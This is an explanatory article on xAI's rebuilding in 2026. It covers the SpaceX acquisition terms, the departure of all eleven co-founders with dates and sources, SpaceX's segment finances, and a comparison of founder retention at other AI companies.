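# The rebuilding of xAI and the departure of its co-founders in 2026

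## What was xAI when SpaceX bought it?

xAI is the artificial intelligence (AI) company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 with eleven researchers and engineers. It makes Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Less than six weeks later, on 12 March, Musk wrote that "xAI was not built right first time around" and that a rebuilding from the foundations was under way, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By 28 March all eleven co-founders had left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

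### The founding

xAI began as a rival to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and then criticised it in public, especially after it set up a for-profit arm and took some $13 billion from Microsoft. In March 2023 Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated a business named X.AI in Nevada, as Metz and McBride reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023). That same month Musk signed an open letter calling on developers to pause the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, looked "a little bit askance" at signing a six-month pause while trying to speed up one's own effort.

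Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. xAI (2023) gave a single goal on its very short launch page, "to understand the true nature of the universe", and named one adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic AI risks. The pitch to investors was more commercial. In *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, Mathews (2024) described a slide deck that promoted xAI's access to data from Musk's other companies, including the carmaker Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X, formerly Twitter. At the launch, xAI said it was separate from X Corp, which owned the social network, but would work closely with it. The two companies remained separate for twenty months.

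The table lists the eleven co-founders. Most entries come from the staff list in *xAI org chart*, which Beltran (2023) compiled four months after the launch, largely from LinkedIn profiles. Ba is missing from that list, so his entry comes from Metz and McBride. Kosic's role comes from the investors' slide deck.

| Co-founder | Previous employer | First role at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind; earlier OpenAI | Member of technical staff, then chief engineer |
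| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto (assistant professor) | Founding team, on leave from the university |
| Zihang Dai | Google (research scientist) | Technical staff |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Reliability engineer and data scientist |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind | Co-founder, no narrower title |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla (technical program manager) | Member of technical staff |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind (research engineer) | Founding member, no narrower title |
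| Christian Szegedy | Google (research scientist) | AI researcher |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google (research scientist) | Founding team, no narrower title |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Mathematician |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind (research scientist) | Member of technical staff |

Seven of the eleven had worked at Google or at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and only Nordeen came from another of Musk's companies. The job titles are less informative, since AI companies use "member of technical staff" for engineers and researchers of almost any seniority.

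The team was strong by the standards of the field. Ba co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. It was the most-cited paper in AI, with 95,460 citations by the time of the launch. Training a neural network involves repeatedly changing its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Adam sets the size of each change separately for every number, using a running record of recent changes. xAI also credited its team with work on batch and layer normalization (two ways to keep the values inside a network in a steady range during training), on the discovery of adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes), and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

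A *model* is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set by training. Grok's model takes in text and produces text. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast body of data. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, such as Claude Code from the rival company Anthropic or OpenAI's Codex. Kroiss came to lead xAI's pretraining team, and Wu its reasoning team, which worked on a model's ability to work through a problem before it answers.

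### What the company had by early 2026

xAI grew quickly. In June 2024 it had around 100 employees, by an estimate that Mathews took from the data firm PitchBook; by the time of the purchase it had about 1,200. Investors had valued it at $24 billion in May 2024 and at $230 billion by November 2025. Seven of the eleven co-founders were still there when SpaceX took over.

The best account of what xAI owned is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before SpaceX sold shares to the public. The filing was also meant to help sell those shares, and some of its claims need checking. According to the filing, xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023 and three more major versions after it. SpaceX wrote that Grok took less than two years to match the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science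 questions, and that no other leading developer had reported getting there so fast. That comparison measures time from each developer's first model. A later entrant should be faster because it starts with better chips and several years of other people's published methods.

Grok and X together had about 520 million monthly users at the end of 2025, but only 89 million, roughly one in six, used Grok's AI features. SpaceX also reported 1.3 billion accounts active over twelve months, a count that by its own definition may include bots. Gerut (2026) noted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* that some countries had recently blocked Grok for producing sexualised fake images of women.

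xAI's other large asset was computing power. Colossus is its group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX put their combined capacity at about one gigawatt, or a billion watts, in June 2026. Inside are graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI; The Next Web counted more than 200,000 of them in March. The speed of construction was unusual. xAI had the first cluster of chips running in 122 days and the first cluster at the second site, Colossus II, in 91. SpaceX set these times against an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre, though that benchmark is for building on empty land, whereas xAI put its first cluster inside the shell of an existing factory. Even with that allowance, the building of data centres was something xAI had plainly done well.

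xAI was also developing Macrohard, whose name plays on Microsoft. SpaceX described it as a platform that would imitate the work people do on computers and eventually run a software company entirely with AI. In *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called it the company's biggest AI bet.

xAI had acquired the social network X on 28 March 2025, when it bought X's parent company, which Musk also controlled. xAI paid entirely in its own shares, worth $33 billion. Some reports give the price as $45 billion because they include X's debt of about $12 billion. The deal gave xAI a place to distribute Grok and a supply of new text, about 350 million posts a day by SpaceX's count. X's investors got shares in a company whose value was rising fast.

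### The terms of the purchase

Ten months later Musk did the same thing on a larger scale. SpaceX bought xAI's holding company, and X came along with it, so that the network now belonged to a subsidiary of a rocket company. Tesla, which had just invested $2 billion in xAI, found itself holding shares in a SpaceX subsidiary. (SpaceX renamed the business twice later in 2026.)

The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Those numbers came from people familiar with the matter, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) made clear, and some of the same people said that a memo had given SpaceX's employees the combined figure. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) has the fullest account of the terms. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and some xAI executives could choose cash instead, at $75.46 for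 each xAI share. The two numbers agree if a SpaceX share was worth $526.59:

0.1433 × $526.59 ≈ $75.46

Gerut gives $526.59 as the price of an xAI share, but that figure fits the exchange ratio only if it is the price of a SpaceX share. By these valuations, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. The acquisition was the largest corporate takeover on record, ahead of the British phone company Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Germany's Mannesmann in 2000.

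The merger valued SpaceX a quarter above the $800 billion valuation from a recent sale of shares by insiders, and xAI about 9% above its November valuation. No outside buyer tested either number. SpaceX treats the merger in its accounts as one between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both. The $250 billion is better read as the rate at which Musk exchanged one group of shareholders' stake for another's than as a price negotiated by two independent parties. Reuters expected that regulators and investors might look into conflicts of interest for this reason.

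### Data centres in orbit

Musk said the purpose of the purchase was to put data centres in space. When he announced the deal, he called AI in space "obviously the only way to scale" in the long run (Fortune, 2026). Gerut observed that the announcement did not mention Grok. Musk gave the same purpose again in March, at the time of the post about rebuilding xAI.

The argument for combining SpaceX and xAI is that SpaceX can launch the computing capacity xAI needs into orbit, where solar power is more plentiful. AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and American generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023 and has grown by less than 3% a year since. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, with no atmosphere in the way, and SpaceX estimates that a solar panel there can yield more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. The satellites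 would carry AI chips, radiate their heat into space and send results down through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network.

Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. SpaceX's filing is more cautious and says the first AI computing satellites could launch "as early as 2028". The planned scale is a bigger obstacle than the timing. To add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, SpaceX would have to launch about a million metric tons into orbit annually, some 135 times the roughly 7,400 tons it had launched in its entire history up to March 2026. The plan also depends on Starship, a giant reusable rocket that had yet to deliver a payload to orbit when SpaceX submitted the filing. None of this rules out the idea, but orbital computing could not help xAI in 2026.

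The merger immediately improved xAI's access to money. The financial publication IFR pointed out that Musk could now use SpaceX's profits, and the proceeds of its upcoming stock market listing, to build data centres. One xAI investor told IFR that "a company that was reliant on consistent capital raises" would suddenly have plenty of capital.

SpaceX's later accounts support this. They also suggest that IFR's figure of about $8 billion a year for SpaceX's profits was too high. The filing restates 2025 results as though SpaceX had owned xAI and X all along, and combines the two in one "AI segment", so xAI's results cannot be separated from X's.

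| SpaceX in 2025, by segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets) | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI (xAI and X) | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

Rockets and Starlink together made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The $8 billion is close to adjusted EBITDA, a different measure that leaves out interest, tax and the cost of equipment wearing out, among other things. With the AI segment included, the group had an operating loss of $2.6 billion. AI also took 61% of the group's capital spending in 2025, and 76% in the first three months of 2026. When SpaceX bought xAI, it was spending far more than it earned, and its spending was still rising.

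## Which co-founders left between 2024 and mid-March 2026?

By mid-March 2026, nine of xAI's eleven co-founders had left, and only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained. Three left between mid-2024 and August 2025. The other six left between 20 January and the week of 12 March 2026, five of them after SpaceX bought the company on 2 February.

Six of the nine co-founders who left announced it themselves, so their departure dates are fairly reliable. The dates for Kyle Kosic and Christian Szegedy come from *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article that cites no source for either. Zihang Dai's date comes from press reports in the week of 12 March.

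| | Co-founder | Date | Work at xAI | Basis for the date | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Oversaw infrastructure | Press report, no source named | OpenAI |
| 2 | Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | AI researcher | Press report, no source named | Nolan names none |
| 3 | Igor Babuschkin | 13 August 2025 | Chief engineer | Own post | Babuschkin Ventures, then River AI |
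| 4 | Greg Yang | 20 January 2026 | Mathematician | Own post | Recovery from illness; informal adviser to xAI |
| 5 | Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | 9 or 10 February 2026, depending on time zone | Led the reasoning team | Own post | No employer named at the time |
| 6 | Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Led research and safety | Own post | No employer named at the time |
| 7 | Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | Led Macrohard | Own post | Time off |
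| 8 | Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Oversaw image generation | Own announcement | Epochal |
| 9 | Zihang Dai | Week of 12 March 2026 | Technical staff | Press report | Epochal |

### The first three

Kosic left first, about a year after the launch, and returned to OpenAI. In February 2026, Nolan counted him among five exits "within the past year", even though the same sentence gives mid-2024 as the date he left. Five is still about right, because Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba had all left in roughly the previous twelve months.

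Szegedy followed in February 2025. The Next Web (2026) called his departure "an early signal", but it was one only in hindsight, because the next co-founder did not leave for another six months.

xAI lost its chief engineer when Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025. On 13 August he wrote on X that he had just finished his last day at "the company that I helped start with Elon Musk in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025). He recalled that when he first met Musk, they talked for hours and agreed on the need for "a new AI company with a different kind of mission". Musk thanked him in a reply and added, "We wouldn't be here without you."

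Babuschkin had been responsible for engineering, infrastructure and applied AI projects, according to The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift*. In the farewell post he said he had built many of the early tools that xAI used to train its models and had helped build the company's supercomputer in Memphis. He planned to start Babuschkin Ventures, a fund for start-ups working on AI safety and on AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

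A year later he had his own company, River AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own models* that it raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, four months after its incorporation. The investment firms General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round. Most businesses that use AI pay for access to a model that the developer keeps, but River AI offers to let customers train and own one. Its commercial focus is quite different from that of the previous year's safety fund.

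### January and February 2026

Yang was the first co-founder to leave in 2026. On 20 January he wrote on X that he was stepping down after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. He had suffered months of unexplained fatigue. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quoted the post, in which Yang gave his own guess, not a medical finding, that he had caught the disease long before and had noticed no symptoms "until I pushed myself hard building xAI and weakened my immune system".

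Yang moved at once into an informal advisory role so that he could "go founder mode on my health", a phrase Business Insider put in the headline of *xAI cofounder is taking a step back*. ("Founder mode" is start-up slang for the intense, hands-on way some founders run their companies.) Later press counts include Yang among the departures, which seems fair because he had given up his job.

Wu and Ba resigned within about a day of each other, a week after the SpaceX purchase. Both announced it on social media, as Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) confirmed. Wu wrote, "I resigned from xAI today," and said he would miss the people, "the warrooms, and all those battles we have fought together". He said it was time for his "next chapter" and wrote of the possibilities now open to a small team.

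Sources differ by a day on when Wu and Ba announced their departures. LatestLY's *Yuhuai 'Tony' Wu, Co-Founder of xAI, Resigns and Thanks Elon Musk* (2026) reproduced Wu's post, stamped 10 February, and The Next Web gives the same date. Nolan says Wu left on Monday, 9 February, and Ba on Tuesday. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* places the two announcements on Tuesday and Wednesday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a post made late in the evening in California is dated the next day in London and India.

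Ba had led xAI's research and safety efforts. His farewell, printed by Business Today (2026), was as warm as Wu's. He offered "enormous thanks" to Musk for bringing the team together and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team". He also joked that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". When a neural network is trained, the gradient measures how the model's error would change with a small change to each parameter, which shows which way to adjust it. Adam, the training method Ba helped invent, uses these gradients.

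In the rest of his post, Ba described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use. According to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), he also predicted that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better versions of themselves, would "likely go live" within twelve months. He expected 2026 to be "the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species". He did not say where he would go next.

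Pohlen left two weeks later, after only a few weeks in charge of Macrohard, the project for AI agents that do office work. Late on Thursday 26 February he posted a note that began "Three years, thousands of PRs [proposed code changes], and a million jokes". He wrote that "no one burns the midnight oil better" than his colleagues, and thanked Musk for teaching him more about "execution, speed, and product perfectionism" than he had thought possible. Business Today reported that he planned to sleep for more than eight hours, write down what he had learned, and then consider what to do next. *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (Sen, 2026) reports that Musk replied with appreciation.

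These farewells are good evidence of when people left. They were all friendly, but that is weak evidence of how people felt about leaving, because they were public messages about a powerful former boss, most of them posted on a social network he controlled.

### Zhang and Dai

Zhang, who oversaw xAI's image generation product, announced on Thursday 12 March that he had left. Musk published the post about rebuilding xAI the same day. Bloomberg reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left. Zhang's last day at work may have been earlier than his announcement, whereas Babuschkin and Pohlen both posted on their last day.

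Dai's exit became public in the same week. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Business Insider, wrote on 16 March that two unnamed co-founders had left the week before. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* named Zhang and Dai as the latest to leave. In about a month, xAI had lost the people in charge of reasoning, of research and safety, of Macrohard and of image generation. Among the large technical teams led by co-founders, pretraining still had Kroiss in charge.

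Zhang and Dai later worked together, and Kroiss joined them after he left xAI. On 24 November 2026 the three launched Epochal, a start-up that aims to teach AI to forecast events. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Zhang has invested $100 million of his own money. Constantin knew of no other named investor.

Epochal is trying to solve a problem caused by training models on an internet that already contains the outcomes of past events. Asking a model to "predict" last year's election, for example, may test only its memory. The company's first product, Time Portal, lets an AI agent browse the web as it stood at any chosen moment in the past 30 years. Epochal says the archive holds more than a trillion pages. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, whose clock, software and downloads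 all match the chosen date, so that the agent cannot detect that it is looking at the past.

To test this, Epochal had agents forecast the answers to 347 open questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events. Weeks later, it put the same questions to agents through Time Portal, with the web set back to the earlier date. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect step. That is good evidence that the replayed web can stand in for the live one. The test did not measure accuracy, because it compared the forecasts with each other and not with what happened. An archive also cannot remove what a model learned in training, so a model may still answer questions about older events from memory. Epochal has not said how it gathered the pages or whether it has licences for them.

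### The other engineers

Other senior people left too. On 11 February Nolan counted at least six other researchers, including Hang Gao, whose public posts showed they had left in the previous few weeks. Several had announced their exits in the week that Wu and Ba left. The Verge reported that some of those leaving said they were starting their own AI companies.

By 16 March the reported number had grown to "about a dozen senior engineers" who, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, had left before the latest co-founders did. This is compatible with Nolan's figure, which was a minimum taken a month earlier from public posts and would have missed anyone who left quietly. Neither Fortune article gives a full list of names, so "about a dozen" is best read as an estimate. A dozen people is roughly 1% of a staff of about 1,200, though a head count is a poor measure of the loss of senior researchers.

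Over the year to February 2026, xAI also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering, according to Nolan. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, left in July 2025, four months after xAI bought the social network, and by February 2026 nobody had replaced her.

### Nine of eleven, nine of twelve or ten of twelve?

In the middle of March, readers could find three different counts of the missing co-founders. Quiroz-Gutierrez had the clearest: nine of the original eleven "not named Musk". The Decoder's report implied nine of twelve, since it spoke of twelve co-founders and said that only Kroiss and Nordeen had stayed "alongside Musk". These two counts agree. Musk is one of the founders and had not left, so including him adds one to the total and one to those still there:

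Without Musk: 11 − 2 = 9 gone

With Musk: 12 − 3 = 9 gone

The third count was wrong. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026) reported that ten of twelve co-founders had left. It described the twelve as people who had founded xAI "with Musk", which would make thirteen founders in all, and subtracted the two who remained. But it named only nine people who had left, the same nine as in the table above, and there was no tenth. Electrek also wrote that the later names on its list had departed "in rapid succession", although they included Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin, whose exits were spread over more than a year.

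The February coverage has the same ambiguity. After Wu and Ba resigned, Reuters, The Verge and Nolan all reported that half of the twelve founders had left, which is correct if Musk is counted. Without him, it was six of eleven, a majority. When Pohlen left on 26 February, Sen's headline still described xAI as losing "half" its founders, although seven had left by then, more than half on either count.

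A reader who adds up the monthly reports can also easily miss a departure. Business Insider's January article on Yang mentioned two other co-founders who had left "last year", which was right for 2025 but leaves out Kosic, who left in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez, again citing Business Insider, reported two co-founder exits in February, but there were three: Wu, Ba and Pohlen. Using that February figure gives a total of eight, although the same article correctly gives nine.

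## Who were the last two co-founders, and how unusual is it to lose them all?

Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, the last two of Musk's eleven co-founders still at xAI, left within days of each other in late March 2026. Kroiss ran pretraining, and Nordeen coordinated the company's work on Musk's behalf. Both reported directly to Musk. Business Insider was first to report both departures, writing on 25 March that Kroiss had told people he was leaving and on 28 March that Nordeen had left the day before. Musk was then the only founder still at xAI.

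### Kroiss and pretraining

Pretraining, which Kroiss ran, is the stage of training on which all the later ones depend. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its error, or loss, is:

loss = −ln *p*

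A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason.

Reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining has produced, because a grader can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes gives one. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each of 16 separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That is about 81% if *p* is 10%, but only 1.6% if *p* is 0.1%. In the second case, all 16 attempts nearly always fail, so training has very little to reinforce. Engineers can partly get around this with worked examples or partial credit, but a weak base model makes all the later work harder.

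A pretraining run can also tie up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a bad decision about the data or the model's design is expensive to undo. When the head of pretraining leaves, the company keeps the code, data and trained models but loses that person's judgement about what to try next and some memory of what has already failed.

Kroiss also worked on Grok Code, xAI's coding effort, but his exact role is unclear. Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* lists him among the people who worked on it and names Guodong Zhang as its leader, while Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* can be read as saying that Kroiss led it.

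His successor in pretraining was Devendra Chaplot, a former researcher at Facebook and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. According to an internal memo from April seen by Business Insider, xAI gave Chaplot the job about a month after he joined and put Beibin Li, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, in charge of the later stages of training for Grok Code.

### Nordeen, Musk's "right-hand operator"

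Nordeen, who was 36, had come from Tesla, where he was a technical program manager on the team behind Autopilot, the carmaker's driver-assistance system. Technical program managers keep large engineering projects on schedule. He also helped build the data centres that Tesla used to train its Full Self-Driving software, according to Wallstreetcn's *All "Co-Founders" Resign, Musk "Completely Restructures" xAI* (2026). That experience was useful at xAI, whose clearest success was building data centres quickly.

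Nordeen was also a longtime friend of Musk's cousin James Musk. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Nordeen was one of several dozen engineers who came over from Tesla and SpaceX to help carry out mass layoffs, according to Wallstreetcn. In his biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson counts Nordeen as one of the "three musketeers" who helped with the takeover.

At xAI, Nordeen coordinated the company's priorities and made sure people carried them out. Business Insider called him Musk's "right-hand operator". A former colleague called him "Musk's handler" and told Business Insider, "I thought he'd go down with the ship."

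His departure was abrupt. He lost access to xAI's systems and disappeared from a group chat that included Musk and hundreds of engineers. His xAI employee badge also disappeared from his X profile. He later posted a photograph of a hiking trail captioned "Touching some grass", internet slang for going outside after too long at a screen.

None of the coverage names a successor to Nordeen. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX senior vice president in charge of Starlink, may come closest. He wrote the April memo and took the title of president of xAI, but running the company is a much bigger job than Nordeen's. Business Insider reported that, after the co-founders left, Musk at times had dozens of people reporting directly to him. A coordinator is especially useful to someone with that many direct reports, and Musk was also running several other companies.

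### How firm is the evidence?

The evidence for these two departures was at first weaker than for most of the earlier nine, because six of those nine co-founders had announced their own exits. The news about Kroiss came from people he had told. The evidence for Nordeen's exit was unnamed sources, a missing badge and a photograph. The Next Web put "reportedly" in its headline, which was reasonable on 28 March.

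The Information, a technology news site, later confirmed that every co-founder except Musk had left, in the 7 May version of its chart of executives at SpaceX and xAI. Constantin reported that Kroiss reappeared in November as a founder of the forecasting start-up Epochal, with Zhang and Zihang Dai.

Whether Nordeen resigned or was dismissed is less clear. Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* says that he resigned, citing Business Insider. But Business Insider's follow-up in April says he was "abruptly cut off from the company systems", which sounds more like a dismissal, though many companies also cut off an employee's access as soon as they receive a resignation. Nordeen's caption is consistent with either.

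### Other AI companies

Fortune (2026) noted in February, when six of xAI's co-founders had left, that AI researchers and founders often change jobs, but it still called the scale of xAI's exits unusual. It gave no figures for other companies.

The table gives those figures for five other AI developers at the end of January 2026, when xAI's run of departures was just beginning, and for xAI on 27 March, the day Nordeen left. Any exits at the other five after January would narrow the gap.

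| Company | Launched | Founders still there | The same, without the leader | Age at the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 10 years |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 5 years |
| Mistral | 2023 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Under 3 years |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 year 7 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 11 months |
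| xAI | July 2023 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 11 | 2 years 8 months |

The table has a column without the leader because "none of eleven" excludes Musk, while the usual figures for other companies include their leaders. Reports that three founders remain at OpenAI, for example, count its chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. If Musk is counted too, xAI has one of twelve founders left, and it ranks last on either measure.

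The French developer Mistral is the closest match to xAI in age, as the two started within a few months of each other. Mistral's three founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, were all still there, as were Anthropic's seven after five years. Both companies were hiring in the same market as xAI, in which Meta had reportedly offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. Competition for talent therefore cannot fully explain the departures from xAI.

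Rivals had already hired founders away from the two youngest companies. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, for Meta in mid-2025. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025, then Barret Zoph and Luke Metz to OpenAI in January 2026. Among xAI's co-founders, Kosic also went to OpenAI, but Babuschkin, Kroiss, Zhang and Dai started their own companies.

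xAI stands out most for the speed of its losses. OpenAI lost eight of its eleven founders in ten years. xAI also lost eight, in the 66 days between Greg Yang's announcement on 20 January and Nordeen's exit on 27 March. Yang left because of illness, but even without him there were seven exits in less than seven weeks. In the two and a half years before that, xAI had lost only three.

### How much can six companies show?

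Founders leave over time, so an older company will usually have fewer of them. One rough way to allow for age is to assume that founders leave at a steady rate. If a share *s* of them remains after *T* years, the share expected after *t* years is:

*s*^(*t*/*T*)

Excluding the leaders, OpenAI still had a fifth of its founders after ten years. At that rate, a company of xAI's age, 2.7 years, would still have 0.2^(2.7/10), or about 65%, which is roughly seven of xAI's eleven co-founders. If each had decided independently whether to leave, the chance that all eleven would be gone by then is about one in 100,000.

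The same calculation for Thinking Machines gives a very different result. It had kept two of its five founders after 11 months, and at that rate a company of xAI's age would have kept about 7%, or fewer than one co-founder in eleven. The chance of losing all of them would be close to 50%. At 11 months, xAI had done better than Thinking Machines, having lost at most one co-founder. With groups this small, two or three departures can determine whether losing every co-founder looks unusual.

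The assumption of independence is also wrong. Founders work together, talk to one another and share a boss. Yuhuai Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within about a day of each other, and three of the last four co-founders to leave ended up at the same start-up. The one-in-100,000 figure is therefore best taken as a sign that the exits had something in common, though it doesn't show what that was.

Companies also use the word "co-founder" differently. OpenAI's eleven co-founders include Musk and Altman, who co-chaired it at launch while running other companies. The usual list of Anthropic's seven co-founders leaves out Benjamin Mann, an early employee who is also often called one. xAI applied the word to its whole starting team of researchers and engineers, several of whom had the title "member of technical staff". Another company might have called some of them early employees, and the loss of eleven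 early employees in under three years would have attracted much less attention. Musk, who stayed, was xAI's only founder in the narrower sense of someone who set up the company and controls it.

That argument has limits, because by 2026 these people had important jobs, whatever their titles had been in 2023. Paul Nary, who studies mergers and acquisitions at the University of Pennsylvania, told Business Insider that the talent at the top was "probably the most valuable part of xAI". He also thought the timing was odd. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and companies in that position normally take steps to keep their best people.

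Tesla, another Musk company, also lost both of its original founders within about five years. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated it in 2003, before Musk invested. Musk forced out Eberhard, Tarpenning followed, and two more chief executives served before Musk took the job in 2008. Tesla still became the world's most valuable carmaker. But it had few competitors in electric cars when they left, as Business Insider noted, whereas xAI was trying to catch up with several well-funded rivals.

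## What did Musk mean by saying xAI was "not built right"?

Musk never explained in detail what he thought was wrong with xAI. The best evidence of what he meant is the news he was replying to and what he posted the next morning, both of which were about hiring.

### The two posts

On Thursday 12 March, an X user commented on the news that xAI had hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, former product and engineering leads at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. CleanTechnica's *Total Mess at Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reproduced the comment: "Fractional Cursor acquisition. xAI taking the right steps." The user was joking that xAI had acquired a fraction of Cursor by hiring two of its leaders. *Elon Musk Admits xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'* (Sherry, 2026) also linked Musk's "not built right" remark to these hires.

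Musk answered in a two-sentence post that xAI "was not built right first time around" and so "is being rebuilt from the foundations up". He added, "Same thing happened with Tesla."

Musk apologised in a separate post on the morning of Friday, 13 March, which NDTV (2026) reproduced. He wrote that over the past few years many talented people had been "declined an offer or even an interview" at xAI, and added, "My apologies." This was addressed to job applicants, and he did not apologise for Grok or the state of the company, though some news reports combined the two posts.

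### People, organisation, priorities or technology?

Musk could have meant at least four things: that xAI had the wrong people, organised them badly, worked on the wrong things or built the wrong technology.

The most direct case is that Musk meant xAI's people. He was replying to a comment about two new recruits, and within a day he was apologising to candidates xAI had missed. But at a staff meeting a month earlier, in February, he had explained the departures differently. He said that some people were "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones, and thanked those who had left for getting xAI so far. That explanation implies that xAI had the right people for a small company and then outgrew them, whereas "not built right first time around" implies that the mistake was made at the beginning.

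Musk may have changed his mind within a month, or he may have been tactful in February. xAI published a video of the meeting, and a transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster* (2026), reads much like a recruitment advertisement, with speaker after speaker inviting viewers to apply. Musk told viewers that "xAI is moving faster than any other company. No one's even close." He was unlikely to tell potential recruits that the company had been put together badly.

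The organisational reading also has good support. Musk spent part of the February meeting on a new structure for xAI, and compared a growing company to an embryo that develops organs, limbs and a tail that "hopefully" disappears. In a post that week, quoted in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* (Gairola, 2026), he said the purpose was "to improve speed of execution". Babu and Hu of Reuters named the four people who would lead the new divisions. The structure had to be redone when it was barely a month old. Two of the four, Toby Pohlen and Guodong Zhang, had left by the time Musk wrote that xAI was being rebuilt, and Manuel Kroiss followed about two weeks later.

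Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI developer, described an older organisational problem. xAI advertised a "flat" structure, with few layers of management. De Kraker called this little more than a marketing pitch and complained of "middle managers and busybodies", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Dipping Into the Rejected Candidates Pile*. By contrast, one of the presenters in February had told viewers that no organisational overhead would get in their way. Neither is a neutral witness, because De Kraker had fallen out with the company and the presenter was recruiting for it.

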